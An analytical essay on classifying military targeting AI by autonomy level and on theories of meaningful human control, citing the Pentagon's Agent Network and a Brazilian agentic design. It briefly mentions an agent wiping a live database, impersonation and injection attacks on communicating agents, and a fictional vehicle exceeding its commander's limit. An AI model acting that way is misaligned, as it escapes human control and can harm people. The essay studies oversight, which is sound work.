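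### One vehicle detector at five levels

In a hypothetical example, a program detects vehicles in drone video and labels them by type. It records forty vehicles on a highway. Five look like mobile rocket launchers, and Vehicle 17 is the closest match. The table follows Sheridan and Verplank's numbering. Its rows all use the same detection software and differ only in what the program is authorized to do after detection.

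| Level | What the program does | If the officer does nothing | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Shows the officer the five likely launchers | No attack | Decision support |
| 4 | Recommends attacking Vehicle 17 | No attack | Decision support |
| 5 | Sends a munition at Vehicle 17 if the officer approves | No attack | Border case, which US policy can class as a semi-autonomous weapon |
| 6 | Sends the munition after 30 seconds unless the officer vetoes it | Attack | Autonomous weapon under human supervision |
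| 7 | Sends the munition and then reports | Attack | Autonomous weapon |

At Levels 3 and 4, an officer who wants to attack has to order someone else, such as an artillery crew, to do it. The officer compares fewer vehicles at Level 4, which may well worsen the decision, but the program's output is still advice.

Decision support ends between Levels 4 and 5, because at Level 5 the program has a munition attached and carries out the attack, which makes it part of a weapon. US policy can still treat that weapon as semi-autonomous if the operator controls the choice of target, and an officer who knows which vehicle would be attacked and can refuse seems to have that control. On Sharkey's scale, however, the program has selected the target and the officer only approves the attack. Level 5 is a borderline case because both descriptions fit what happens on the screen.

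The classification also depends on what the officer approves. If the officer authorises an attack on Vehicle 17, or on all five listed vehicles, a person has approved particular targets. If the officer authorises attacks on "any launcher on this highway until dark", the program will choose vehicles that nobody has seen yet. Since a type of vehicle is not a "specific target group" under US policy, the system would be an autonomous weapon, even though someone pressed "approve" at the start.

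The system becomes an autonomous weapon when it moves from Level 5 to Level 6, because it no longer needs consent. If the officer can't respond because the screen freezes or three alerts arrive at once, a Level 6 system launches the munition anyway, which a Level 5 system would not do. A Level 6 system can still count as "operator-supervised" if its design lets the operator end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Thirty seconds may or may not be enough time to do so. At Level 7 the officer learns of the attack after it has begun, so supervision in this sense would require a way to recall the munition in flight.

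These classifications follow the 2023 text, and the revision that the White House ordered in June 2026 could move the boundaries.

### Where Level 3 means something else

This argument applies only to scales on which a Level 3 system stops at offering options, including the "deciding" column of the NASA team's grid. At Level 3 on Sharkey's scale, in PACT and in the NASA grid's "acting" column, the system acts once a human approves. A targeting system at that level is a border case, like the one in the highway example.

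On several other scales, a cap at Level 3 does not make a system decision support. If attacking launchers were one of the constrained tasks that Annett and Giordano allow at Level 3, the vehicle detector would be part of an autonomous weapon under human supervision. Zheng and colleagues' A3 is one step above the level they label decision support, Dresp-Langley's Level 3 is full autonomy, and Clough's Level 3 does not specify who decides to fire. A buyer who assumes that a product truthfully labelled "Level 3" on one of these scales only gives advice could therefore be wrong.

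Developers also have a reason to prefer a milder label, because each one brings less scrutiny under the directive. Gubrud (2015) criticised the original 2012 version for exempting semi-autonomous weapons from the certification by three senior officials that it required for new lethal autonomous ones. The 2023 version largely keeps that exemption, and the directive does not apply to programs that aren't weapons. It therefore matters whether a product described as Level 4 is really a Level 5 system with a well-designed interface.

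### What the label requires

A targeting program should be called decision support, whatever its autonomy level, only if it does not carry out the attack itself, does not treat silence as approval, and has no direct link to a weapon.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call the ban on execution "non-self-execution". In their design, an AI model may produce summaries, warnings or sets of options, but its output cannot directly trigger force or coercion. Only authorised people can turn a reviewed output into an operational decision. They wrote the paper in response to a public dispute in 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon over restrictions on military use of Anthropic's AI models. Their main worry is that a commercial supplier could shape a state's military choices. They argue for the design without testing it in an experiment, but an inspector can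 check the ban by looking for any path by which the program's output starts an attack without a further human act.

The rule about silence excludes Level 6 and any system that works like it, such as a program that labels its output a "recommendation" but passes it to an artillery unit when a timer runs out. Standing approvals can have a similar effect. If an officer agrees in the morning to every recommendation above 95% confidence, later attacks need no further decision, and the officer has approved a rule without seeing the targets.

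The ban on a direct link to a weapon is more contentious, because a linked program might still be set only to recommend. Blanchard and Bruun include connection to a weapon among the features that determine how easily an error leads to harm. They report that some experimental programmes already connect decision-support software to live fire-control systems, so that the AI can cue a weapon automatically for its user. If there is no such connection, somebody has to pass on an order and may notice that Vehicle 17 is a fuel tanker. A connection could also make it possible to move a system from Level 4 to Level 5 with just a software update.

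Headquarters and weapons increasingly share the same networks, which arguably makes "direct" a matter of degree. A program that writes a complete fire order and leaves the officer only to click "send" is formally at Level 4 but works almost like Level 5. One workable test is whether someone other than the officer at the screen has to accept the order before any weapon moves. A Patriot in manual mode would fail this test, which seems right because it is a weapon whose operator currently makes the decision to fire, and an outsider cannot see which mode is on. Blanchard and Bruun would let the category change with the use, which describes the Patriot more accurately but is harder to write into a label that has to stay valid over time.

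Wei and Shu also want personnel to be able to reject an output without disrupting the work and to trace which model and data produced it, and they want doubtful or serious cases to go automatically to a higher level of review. These demands concern the quality of the decision, so a program with hidden sources still counts as decision support, though of poor quality.

Blanchard and Bruun warn that officers under time pressure may come to approve recommendations passively, and that armed forces would then be using a decision-support system as a "de facto" autonomous weapon. Their example is Habsora, or "Gospel", which Israel reportedly used in Gaza to recommend targets from aggregated intelligence. People kept formal authority to strike, but the system was reportedly set up for rapid targeting cycles, with little to delay an attack once a target was recommended.

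It is more practical to base the decision-support label on what a program can initiate and to judge the quality of human control separately, although this means the label cannot serve as evidence of that control. If the label depended on whether users were thinking, the same software would become a weapon whenever they stopped, and nobody could classify it before deployment.

### How the two kinds of system compare

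In their June 2025 comparison of autonomous weapons and decision support systems, Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. Decision support can appear in all four phases, whereas autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase. Blanchard and Bruun think the use of decision support for setting overall goals is still mostly an aspiration, however.

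Military software can influence who is attacked without firing a weapon. Some programs reportedly nominate people as targets because their patterns of daily life resemble those of existing suspects, and an American start-up has advertised a chatbot to help choose munitions. Once operators have chosen a target, an Israeli system known as "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses phone locations to tell them when that person reaches a given place. After an attack, other programs help to assess the damage.

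In their terms, an autonomous weapon *executes* a targeting decision, while decision support *informs* one. An autonomous weapon's users decide in advance, in general terms, what it may attack, and the weapon applies that decision to particular objects. In the highway example, a commander would authorise attacks on launchers, and the weapon would select Vehicle 17. With decision support, the officer would read the output and then decide whether to attack Vehicle 17.

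Both kinds of system share the technical weaknesses of AI, so keeping a vehicle detector at Level 3 does not make it better at telling a launcher from a crane. Users may be unable to see why a model reached its answer. Battlefield data may be incomplete or wrong, and an enemy can tamper with it. Models often fail in conditions their designers did not plan for, and they can have racial and gender biases. Blanchard and Bruun note that such failures can be very hard to predict or notice, sometimes until they have already done serious harm.

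Autonomous weapons and decision-support programs differ in how their errors lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher attacks the lorry unless something stops it. If a decision-support program makes the same mistake, the lorry is attacked only if someone believes the identification and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect.

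A hypothetical example shows how much protection the extra step can give. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use the highway in a day and ten of them are launchers. The detector finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, or about 20 vehicles. Fewer than a third of its roughly 29 alerts are correct. A Level 7 system that attacked every flagged vehicle would hit about 20 that weren't launchers. If the same detector only made recommendations, and officers rejected 90% of its false alerts, they would attack about two.

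Faster decisions can offset that advantage. Suppose the faster process lets the same headquarters monitor ten such highways, which produces about 200 false alerts a day. If the officers have less time for each alert and reject only 80% of the false ones, they attack about 40 wrong vehicles a day. That is still far fewer than a Level 7 system would hit on ten highways, but twice as many as it would hit on one. Blanchard and Bruun similarly argue that faster decisions allow more attacks in a short period and leave less time to discover that civilians are present.

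The two kinds of system therefore need different safeguards. For an autonomous weapon, Blanchard and Bruun mention limits on target types, area and duration, and ways for a supervisor to intervene. For decision support, they emphasise users' ability to challenge, correct or disregard what they see. They also suggest that decision support changes the human role in a more complex and wide-ranging way, because it shapes people's judgement at many points before an attack. They draw on published literature and consultations with experts, so they identify how harm could arise but do not measure how often it does. Their work still shows that decision support can lead to harm in a different way from an autonomous weapon, and that the harm is not necessarily smaller.

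### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a large system of this kind, in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. DOW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense. Agent Network's AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pentagon's digital and AI office leads the project with the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The contractors include Palantir, whose software underlies the Maven Smart System already in military use, and Lumbra, a newer company that builds software to coordinate AI agents.

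The Department of War states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. The department does not assign the system a level of autonomy. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the closest match is Level 3 if the agents present several options and Level 4 if they present one. By the department's account, the system complies with the ban on carrying out attacks. The promise that commanders make every decision also seems to rule out approval by silence, although the announcement does not describe what happens when a commander fails to respond.

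The statement about selection is true if "select" means making the final choice, but it would be misleading if readers took it to mean that the agents have no part in choosing. The department defines selection as identifying targets for engagement, and an agent that picks three convoys out of a day's intelligence and presents them as options for attack has at least begun to do that.

It is less clear whether the agents have a direct link to weapons. The CDAO, the office in charge, describes the project's scope on its website as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Executing the kill chain includes engaging the target, but the phrase could mean that agents advise staff while people carry out the strike, which would still be decision support. It could also mean that an agent passes an approved target to a weapon, which would bring that part of the network to Level 5. A single label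 may not fit the whole network, since agents that compare campaign plans could have quite different powers from those that help direct a strike.

Actions other than strikes also matter. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, who says agents have compressed weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon but also mentions a business whose agent wiped a live database. A military agent with permission to redirect a surveillance drone or edit a target file could do harm without using a weapon. It would be decision support only for the strike, because it would take those other actions on its own.

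Defense One also cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, who argues that language models can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, or piece of text. When a task requires more, he says, they will make things up. That is a reason to check their answers, but the argument applies less strongly to agents, which can work through many steps and use other software for calculations.

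A Pentagon intelligence security official with no direct role in Agent Network gave Defense One a more practical warning. The official said that many defence offices are starting to deploy agents, that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. If that is right, it will also be hard to confirm that every agent has stayed within its cap. For example, somebody has to notice when a unit gives fire-control software access to an agent that could previously only read intelligence reports, because that access changes what the agent can do.

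### A proposal for Brazil

Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology set out the limits of such a system in more detail in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*. The paper describes a design for Brazil's navy, army and air force. The design is a concept with no prototype, and the armed forces have not adopted it.

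In this design, a coordinating agent receives a request from a commander or staff officer and divides it into tasks for specialised agents, each with access only to the data and tools its role requires. The agents would support decisions, analyse the current situation, compare long-term investments and suggest countermeasures. Supporting decisions includes ranking targets by criteria the command has set beforehand, with a justification the officer can trace to its sources.

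Braga and colleagues vary the agents' freedom with the kind of work:

- In administrative work, agents may search and combine non-sensitive data more freely, but they produce only reports and analyses.
- In strategic work, they produce analyses and scenarios, and generals and the defence ministry make the decisions.
- In operational work, they propose courses of action, which the commander has to approve.
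- In tactical work, they may read live sensor data but only issue alerts and suggestions, and anything that affects a weapon remains under direct human control.

Setting a limit for each function and set of circumstances is more informative than giving the whole system one number. The design clearly meets two of the conditions for decision support. Braga and colleagues exclude the autonomous execution of "kinetic or offensive actions", and they require a person to authorise any recommendation before it takes effect, so silence cannot count as approval.

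The approval gate makes it unclear whether the system is linked to weapons. Every recommendation that could affect an operational or weapon system has to pass through the gate. The system is at Level 4 if an officer reads the recommendation and then gives an order by separate means, and at Level 5 if approval sends a command straight to a weapon. The rule for tactical work suggests a separate order, but a diagram with a gate between the agents and the weapons could describe either arrangement, so the engineers who build the system would have to settle which one applies.

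A gate also does not protect the recommendation itself. An enemy who plants a false report could persuade the officer to approve the wrong target. Braga and colleagues cite research in which attacks on groups of communicating agents, including impersonation and malicious instructions, succeeded up to 100% of the time when the systems lacked adequate safeguards. They therefore want the system to authenticate the source of every instruction, isolate untrusted data and flag agents that drift from their assigned task.

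They propose to test a future prototype in a simulated joint exercise, with measures including the quality of its recommendations, how many come with a complete chain of evidence, and how much time it saves compared with people working alone. They would also record how often people override the system and how long they take to approve its recommendations, and they count both as the "cost" of human oversight. Calling approval time a "cost" could encourage developers to shorten it, even though the officer uses some of that time to check whether Vehicle 17 is a launcher.

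## What does meaningful human control require?

A targeting program can meet every condition for decision support even if the officers who use it understand very little of what they approve, so meeting those conditions doesn't establish that the officers control the attacks that follow. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the treaty article obliging states to review new weapons. In 2013 Article 36 urged the British government to regulate autonomous weapons and argued that efforts to prohibit them should centre on defining such control "over individual attacks", but it explained the phrase only briefly. Article 36 (2016) described it as a way of structuring the debate.

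In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) start from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer signals it, without understanding why, does not provide that control. Moyes, who runs Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control." He and Roff use the word "meaningful" to mark work that diplomats still have to do.

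### From a phrase to conditions

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) illustrates the second premise with a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. A human fires the weapon, but that person's control is far from meaningful. The paper places a soldier with a sword at the other extreme.

Article 36 set three conditions in 2013, which Horowitz and Scharre summarise. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why a given object has been proposed as a target. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey chaired, asked for considerably more. It wanted commanders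 to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, react to any changes since the planning, have time to deliberate, and be able to abort the attack quickly.

Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody has ever fought that way. Catapult crews had no live view of what they were hitting, and a soldier who throws a rock cannot call it back. They look instead at how people use weapons now and ask what the uncontroversial cases have in common. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may be carrying out a choice that lawyers, staff and commanders made days earlier. At least 30 countries own defensive systems that shoot at incoming missiles or rockets under human supervision, without a button press for each one. From these cases they derive three conditions:

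- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

No single person needs to have all the information. The pilot may rely on the staff who chose the target, and each of them is responsible for their own part. The conditions also do not require anyone to be able to intervene after launch.

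A weakness of this method is that existing practice will usually meet a standard drawn from it. Horowitz and Scharre say that supervised defensive systems have operated for decades without raising significant questions about their legality or appropriateness. Yet their real-world example of the accountability problem is the Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots.

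They also leave open whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or just a principle for complying with existing ones. The difference would matter for a future weapon that met the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precautions perfectly. If human control is a separate requirement, the weapon could still be illegal because no person had enough control over it. Otherwise, there would be nothing left to object to.

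### Before, during and after an attack

Roff and Moyes set out requirements for before, during and after an attack. Before a war, designers should build technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, that fails safely, and that suits real users rather than ideal ones in a laboratory. The military should also restrict where people may use it, since a weapon that behaves predictably in a desert may not do so in a city. During an attack, a commander has to weigh what the weapon will probably do in that location against the risk of unwanted results. This becomes harder as the area grows, the surroundings become more complex and the weapon runs for longer. Afterwards, someone must be accountable for the attack, and people who expect to be held accountable are likely to take more care beforehand.

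The requirement for human control over individual attacks is the most demanding. On this account, a general who approves a month's campaign has not controlled the attacks within it, and an autonomous weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. Roff and Moyes base this on the legal requirement that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" take precautions. If software allowed a commander to treat a week of strikes across a province as one attack, that duty would require only a single judgment based on very little information.

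However, it is unclear how large a single attack can be. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that one attack can involve many uses of force against many objects, and that the law sets no practical limit on how far apart the objects may be or how long the attack may last. So the drone swarm that hunts a scattered tank formation might be making one attack or thirty separate ones.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, trace the problem to how such weapons work. Something in the environment triggers the weapon, so its user does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when. They recommend combining three types of control:

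- Limits on the weapon's use, such as which types of target it may attack, for how long and over what area, along with a way to deactivate it.
- Limits on the setting, such as using it only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out while it operates.
- Arrangements for a person to supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

Their legal test is whether the user can be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and can limit them as the law requires. They add that ethics may call for tighter limits on weapons aimed at people.

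Their account would be the easiest of these to turn into rules, because an inspector can check a one-hour time limit more easily than whether a decision was "informed". But it fits weapons much better than systems that give advice. A program that nominates targets from a server at headquarters has no flight time to restrict, and running it for fewer hours a day would not make its list more accurate.

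### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base two conditions for meaningful human control on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors may see a good reason to help an injured person in the street and still be unable to act on it, so the process does not respond to reasons as it should. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin toss their own method and cannot blame it for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the "process" to include machines.

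Their first condition, *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They explain it with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if their belief would change with the facts. Suppose an officer uses a system to find out whether there are children at a target. The system tracks that fact if two statements are true:

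1. If children were present, the system would report them.
2. If no children were present, it would not report any.

Both statements concern what the system would do in other situations, so a run of correct answers does not prove them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that correctly labelled the wolves and huskies in its test photographs. It had learned to detect snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking also requires the system to adapt when the relevant people's reasons change, for example when a commander learns something that makes an attack wrong.

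The second condition, *tracing*, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who properly understands the system and its moral significance. That person need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for it because they chose to drink earlier. Similarly, a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system has a duty to check in advance that it will allow them to do what they ought to do. If its designers made a proper check impossible, responsibility may pass to them. The condition is meant to prevent a "responsibility gap", which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

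Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can meet both conditions and still pursue bad goals. The reasons it tracks may also be those of a legislator or designer rather than its operator, so a weapon that did not carry out an operator's order to fire on a hospital could still satisfy the tracking condition. Somebody has to decide whose reasons the system should track, and engineers cannot settle that by testing.

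### A torpedo and a target list

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) observes that few people would say a guided torpedo makes a moral decision when it hits its target. People made the decision at launch, and the torpedo carries it out.

Suppose a submarine's crew has followed an enemy frigate for an hour, identified it by its engine noise and searched the surrounding sea. The captain fires a homing torpedo that nobody can recall. At 50 knots, the torpedo takes about six and a half minutes to travel ten kilometres. A merchant ship moving at 15 knots travels three kilometres in that time, so the captain has to know that no merchant ship is within about three kilometres of the torpedo's path.

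On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the torpedo's pursuit is at Level 10 because it steers and detonates without regard to anyone. It still largely meets both conditions. The captain's reasons for firing are to sink this frigate and spare other ships. The crew would not have fired on a tanker, and the torpedo follows the frigate if it turns. The torpedo cannot recognise a neutral ship, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracking to people and machines together, and the crew has already dealt with that risk. Tracking has a gap in the last six minutes, because the torpedo would hit the frigate even if it surrendered after launch. Shells and most missiles have the same gap, which grows with flight time. Tracing is simpler because the captain understood the target, the weapon and the waters and chose to fire.

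The torpedo is only a Level 1 weapon on Sharkey's scale, because a person selected its target. But suppose the navy has closed a stretch of water to all traffic and knows that one enemy submarine is inside, though not exactly where. A torpedo that searches the area and attacks the first submarine it finds is at Sharkey's Level 5, with no human involvement after launch. It could still meet both conditions if the navy is right about what is in the water. A low level of autonomy is therefore not necessary for control on either scale.

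The same torpedo, at the same autonomy level, would fail the tracking condition in a busy strait if it could not distinguish the submarine from a ferry. It could still meet the tracing condition, because the captain knowingly took the risk. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention two harder cases: a mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature, and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They think there is no clear boundary between carrying out a human decision and making one, and that experts will have to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders.

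A hypothetical program scores buildings by how likely they are to be enemy command posts. Each morning it shows an officer the ten highest-scoring addresses, and the officer chooses which to attack and passes the order to an air unit. The program has no link to a weapon. It is at Level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and Level 2 on Sharkey's, and it is decision support by any reasonable definition.

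The program learned to look for buildings with many visitors after midnight, because command posts in its training data had them. Bakeries can have them too, and the program would nominate either, so it does not track the difference that matters. An officer who examined drone footage could correct the mistake, and then the people and program together might pass. But this officer sees only an address and a score for each building and has two minutes to review it.

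Tracing fails as well. The officer does not know what drives the score. The engineers do, but they don't know that officers order strikes without another source. The commander who asked for ten targets a day knows neither. An inquiry could blame the commander for using the program without finding out how it worked, much as a court blames a drunk driver. That would assign responsibility for the attack, but nobody would have had the understanding that control requires.

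A low level of autonomy is therefore not enough either. The army could improve control over the list without changing the system's level of autonomy, by showing officers the underlying evidence, giving them more time and letting them reject all ten addresses. Experiments on human oversight provide some evidence of how well such measures work.

### Different controls for different weapons

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that any single formula for all weapons will be too loose or too strict. They consider a Dutch proposal too loose because it locates human control in the planning of an operation. That may work for a fixed target such as a bridge, but not for targets that appear unexpectedly among civilians. Strict uniform requirements, on the other hand, could outlaw defences such as the Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome, which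 shoots down rockets.

They ask first what human control is for, and find three purposes. It should stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, make it possible to hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. Their if-then rules turn these purposes into a required level for each weapon and task. A person should normally choose the targets, as at Levels 1 and 2 of their version of Sharkey's scale, but states could agree on exceptions:

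- Level 3, where a person approves the program's choice, could be enough for a planned attack on a known target, because people have already chosen it and the approver only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It could also be enough in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert.
- Level 4, where a person can override the program, could be acceptable for purely defensive systems.
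- Level 5 would be ruled out, unless the limits on area and time were so tight that the choice of target was entirely and reliably a human one.

Some features would push a weapon back towards Levels 1 and 2 because they make it less predictable. These include learning, working in a swarm and "loitering", which means waiting over an area for a target to appear.

The scheme distinguishes between weapons that seem similar. Amoroso and Tamburrini count an attack as Level 1 if an operator identifies a column of tanks and fires a salvo of homing missiles at it, even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They are more doubtful about the British Brimstone missile, which can search for and attack targets in a "kill box" that its operator has drawn on a map. The operator has to believe that the box contains valid targets, but the missile selects them.

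Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that an early Brimstone, which could work only in this way, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let people select targets with a laser. They see this as evidence that even the missile's users had doubts about offensive autonomy. But one air force's rules for one war are weak support for a general objection, and better evidence that acceptable control depends on the setting.

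Amoroso and Tamburrini require more than the right level. They also want systems to present information in terms people can understand and to explain their suggestions, and they want training that counters automation bias. In 2019 they judged that deep neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI, mostly could not meet the first two requirements. The list of suspected command posts satisfies their default level but would not meet these further requirements.

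The drawback of this approach is its complexity. Governments would have to negotiate exceptions for particular weapons and uses, and they would probably disagree about what counts as "defensive" or "without civilians". A single standard is easier to state, but diplomats would have the same arguments when they applied it.

### Is the demand a ban in disguise?

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* that some versions of meaningful human control are "bans in disguise". A rule that a person must direct or supervise every attack would prohibit any weapon from operating fully autonomously, however well it performs. It would outlaw some missile defences that have to react faster than people can. It might also cover ordinary munitions that split into several warheads, if each impact counted as an attack.

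The charge is fair against some of those Wood criticises. Human Rights Watch (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that "would select and engage targets without meaningful human control", so by definition such a weapon cannot be under that control. However, the organisation does little to hide its aim, since it campaigns openly for a ban. The Robot Arms Control committee's demand for a way to abort every attack would also exclude the torpedo.

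Wood also names Roff and Moyes, but they are a poor fit. They allow one attack to include many uses of force, and they accept that a timely intervention may come from another system instead of a person. A ship's gun that shoots down a salvo of missiles could arguably meet their requirements if a commander had activated it against that threat. They do forbid a weapon from going from one attack to the next by itself, which is a serious restriction but leaves room for useful autonomous weapons.

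Wood uses an office thermostat to object to tracking, the condition that a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons. Suppose a colleague who becomes ill in the cold is coming to a meeting. That is a moral reason to warm the room, but the thermostat cannot respond to it. Wood thinks the owner still controls the thermostat and has simply been forgetful. Weapons cannot respond to moral reasons either, and no law requires them to, because the law applies to the people who use them.

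This is a good reply to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conclusion that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition partly because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. The torpedo would fail by that standard too. But the reply doesn't defeat the condition itself if the condition applies to people and machines together, as their definition suggests. For example, an owner who remembers the meeting can turn up the heating when the thermostat would not.

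Wood describes meaningful control in two ways, and the stricter one is better. It requires users to understand a system well enough to reasonably foresee its results and narrow them, which is close to the legal standard that Boulanin and colleagues propose. Someone who fires blindly into the air would fail this test. Elsewhere, though, Wood says that this person has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land, and is using that control criminally. This view is too generous because it would allow people to have meaningful control without any idea whom they might hit, so requiring such control would protect nobody.

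Wood's positive argument is stronger. Wood borrows the researcher Sean Welsh's distinction between the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people write them, and places meaningful control in the policy loop. The example is an anti-tank weapon whose radar, sound and vibration sensors can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander can keep it away from farmland, send it out only at night, set it to switch off after an hour and require several sensors to agree before it attacks.

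Such choices can change the expected number of mistaken attacks even when the software is the same and nobody supervises it. Suppose the weapon mistakes one bulldozer in five for a tank. The commander should expect 0.2 mistaken attacks in a patch of desert with a single bulldozer, and four next to a construction site with twenty.

Wood believes that if a commander orders the destruction of every armoured vehicle in a grid square, each hit carries out the commander's will. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably still object, seeing the same gap as in the Brimstone's kill box. The disagreement is about whether choosing a description amounts to choosing the things that match it. It nearly does when the commander has good, recent evidence of what is in the square, but less so as time passes and the area grows. Wood accepts much of this, asking for narrow limits on time and area and advising against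 weapons that keep learning in the field, so the argument permits fewer weapons than it first appears to. It also assumes that states act in good faith, and outsiders would find it hard to check how carefully a commander had set a weapon's limits.

The paper ends with a distinction that applies to the list of command posts. A "will-extending" system helps people achieve something they have decided on, while a "will-offloading" system decides for them. Wood considers decision support the typical example of offloading, because users see the machine's recommendation first and it frames everything they think afterwards, but adds that good design and training can prevent this. The distinction seems to describe how people use a system more than what kind of system it is, since a commander who accepts an autonomous weapon's default settings without reading them has also offloaded the decision.

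### Judgment, involvement and command

The American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is flexible enough to cover the torpedo. The Pentagon's directive makes it somewhat more specific by requiring, as Wood notes, that autonomous weapons be understandable to trained operators, show their status clearly and have clear procedures for turning functions on and off. But the phrase alone provides no way to show that a given level of judgment was too low.

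A person can also have judgment or control without the other. A commander may judge wisely and then launch a weapon that doesn't stay within its limits, while the person watching the light bulb controls the trigger without exercising any judgment. The UN expert group's current wording, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", includes both. Wood suspects that the older phrase had become too political for some states and sees no change in the underlying idea. Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" seems to require less, because the person watching the bulb is involved. Both phrases imply, as Amoroso and Tamburrini argue, that control should vary with the circumstances, but neither specifies how.

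Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would replace "control". They define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. They argue that this defeats the purpose of autonomy, because an enemy can jam the connection and waiting for a person takes time. They prefer mission command, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why but leave them to work out how.

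In their fictional example, a robot vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, and it takes the detour because the commander's main purpose was to save the soldier. The commander later approves the decision.

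Few people would object to that in an ambulance, but in an armed vehicle the same logic would let a machine relax a limit because it calculated that the mission required it, and approval might come only after the attack. Human subordinates know they can be punished for exceeding an order, and Roff and Moyes regard this as part of what keeps force under control. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, and they rely instead on the commander's confidence in a tested system. They also say that there is always a chain of people responsible for a deployment. Tracing also requires that someone in that chain understood what the system would do.

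Part of the dispute is about what "control" means. Horowitz and Scharre's account does not require intervention after launch, so a well-informed order to an autonomous system could satisfy it.

An earlier work with the same main title, Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), sets out a more definite procedure for this idea. Some systems act too fast for people to follow, and others act so slowly that nobody can stay attentive. Devitt proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients record how they want to be treated if they can no longer decide. Officers would study a system in simulation, slowing down a near-instant cyber defence or speeding up a long undersea patrol, and then authorise particular actions in advance. This would create a written record of Wood's policy loop that investigators could examine after an incident. The medical comparison is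 imperfect because commanders, unlike patients, are making decisions about other people's bodies.

A directive also covers only what its writers foresaw. According to Van Diggelen and colleagues, people who decide in advance have time to think, but their information is less accurate than it would be during the operation, when they may have no time. They recommend settling as many moral decisions as possible beforehand while keeping the ability to make late corrections. The submarine's captain cannot make late corrections, so the checks before launch must remain valid for six and a half minutes.

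## Does a human approval step give real control?

A person who approves a program's recommendations can accept wrong ones because of automation bias, or reject sound ones in favour of their own judgement because of algorithm aversion. An approval step prevents mistaken attacks only if the approver can tell wrong recommendations from sound ones, and an officer with two minutes to look at ten addresses and their scores probably can't. Researchers have begun to measure how well people make this distinction in military tasks, though so far mostly in short experiments and exercises.

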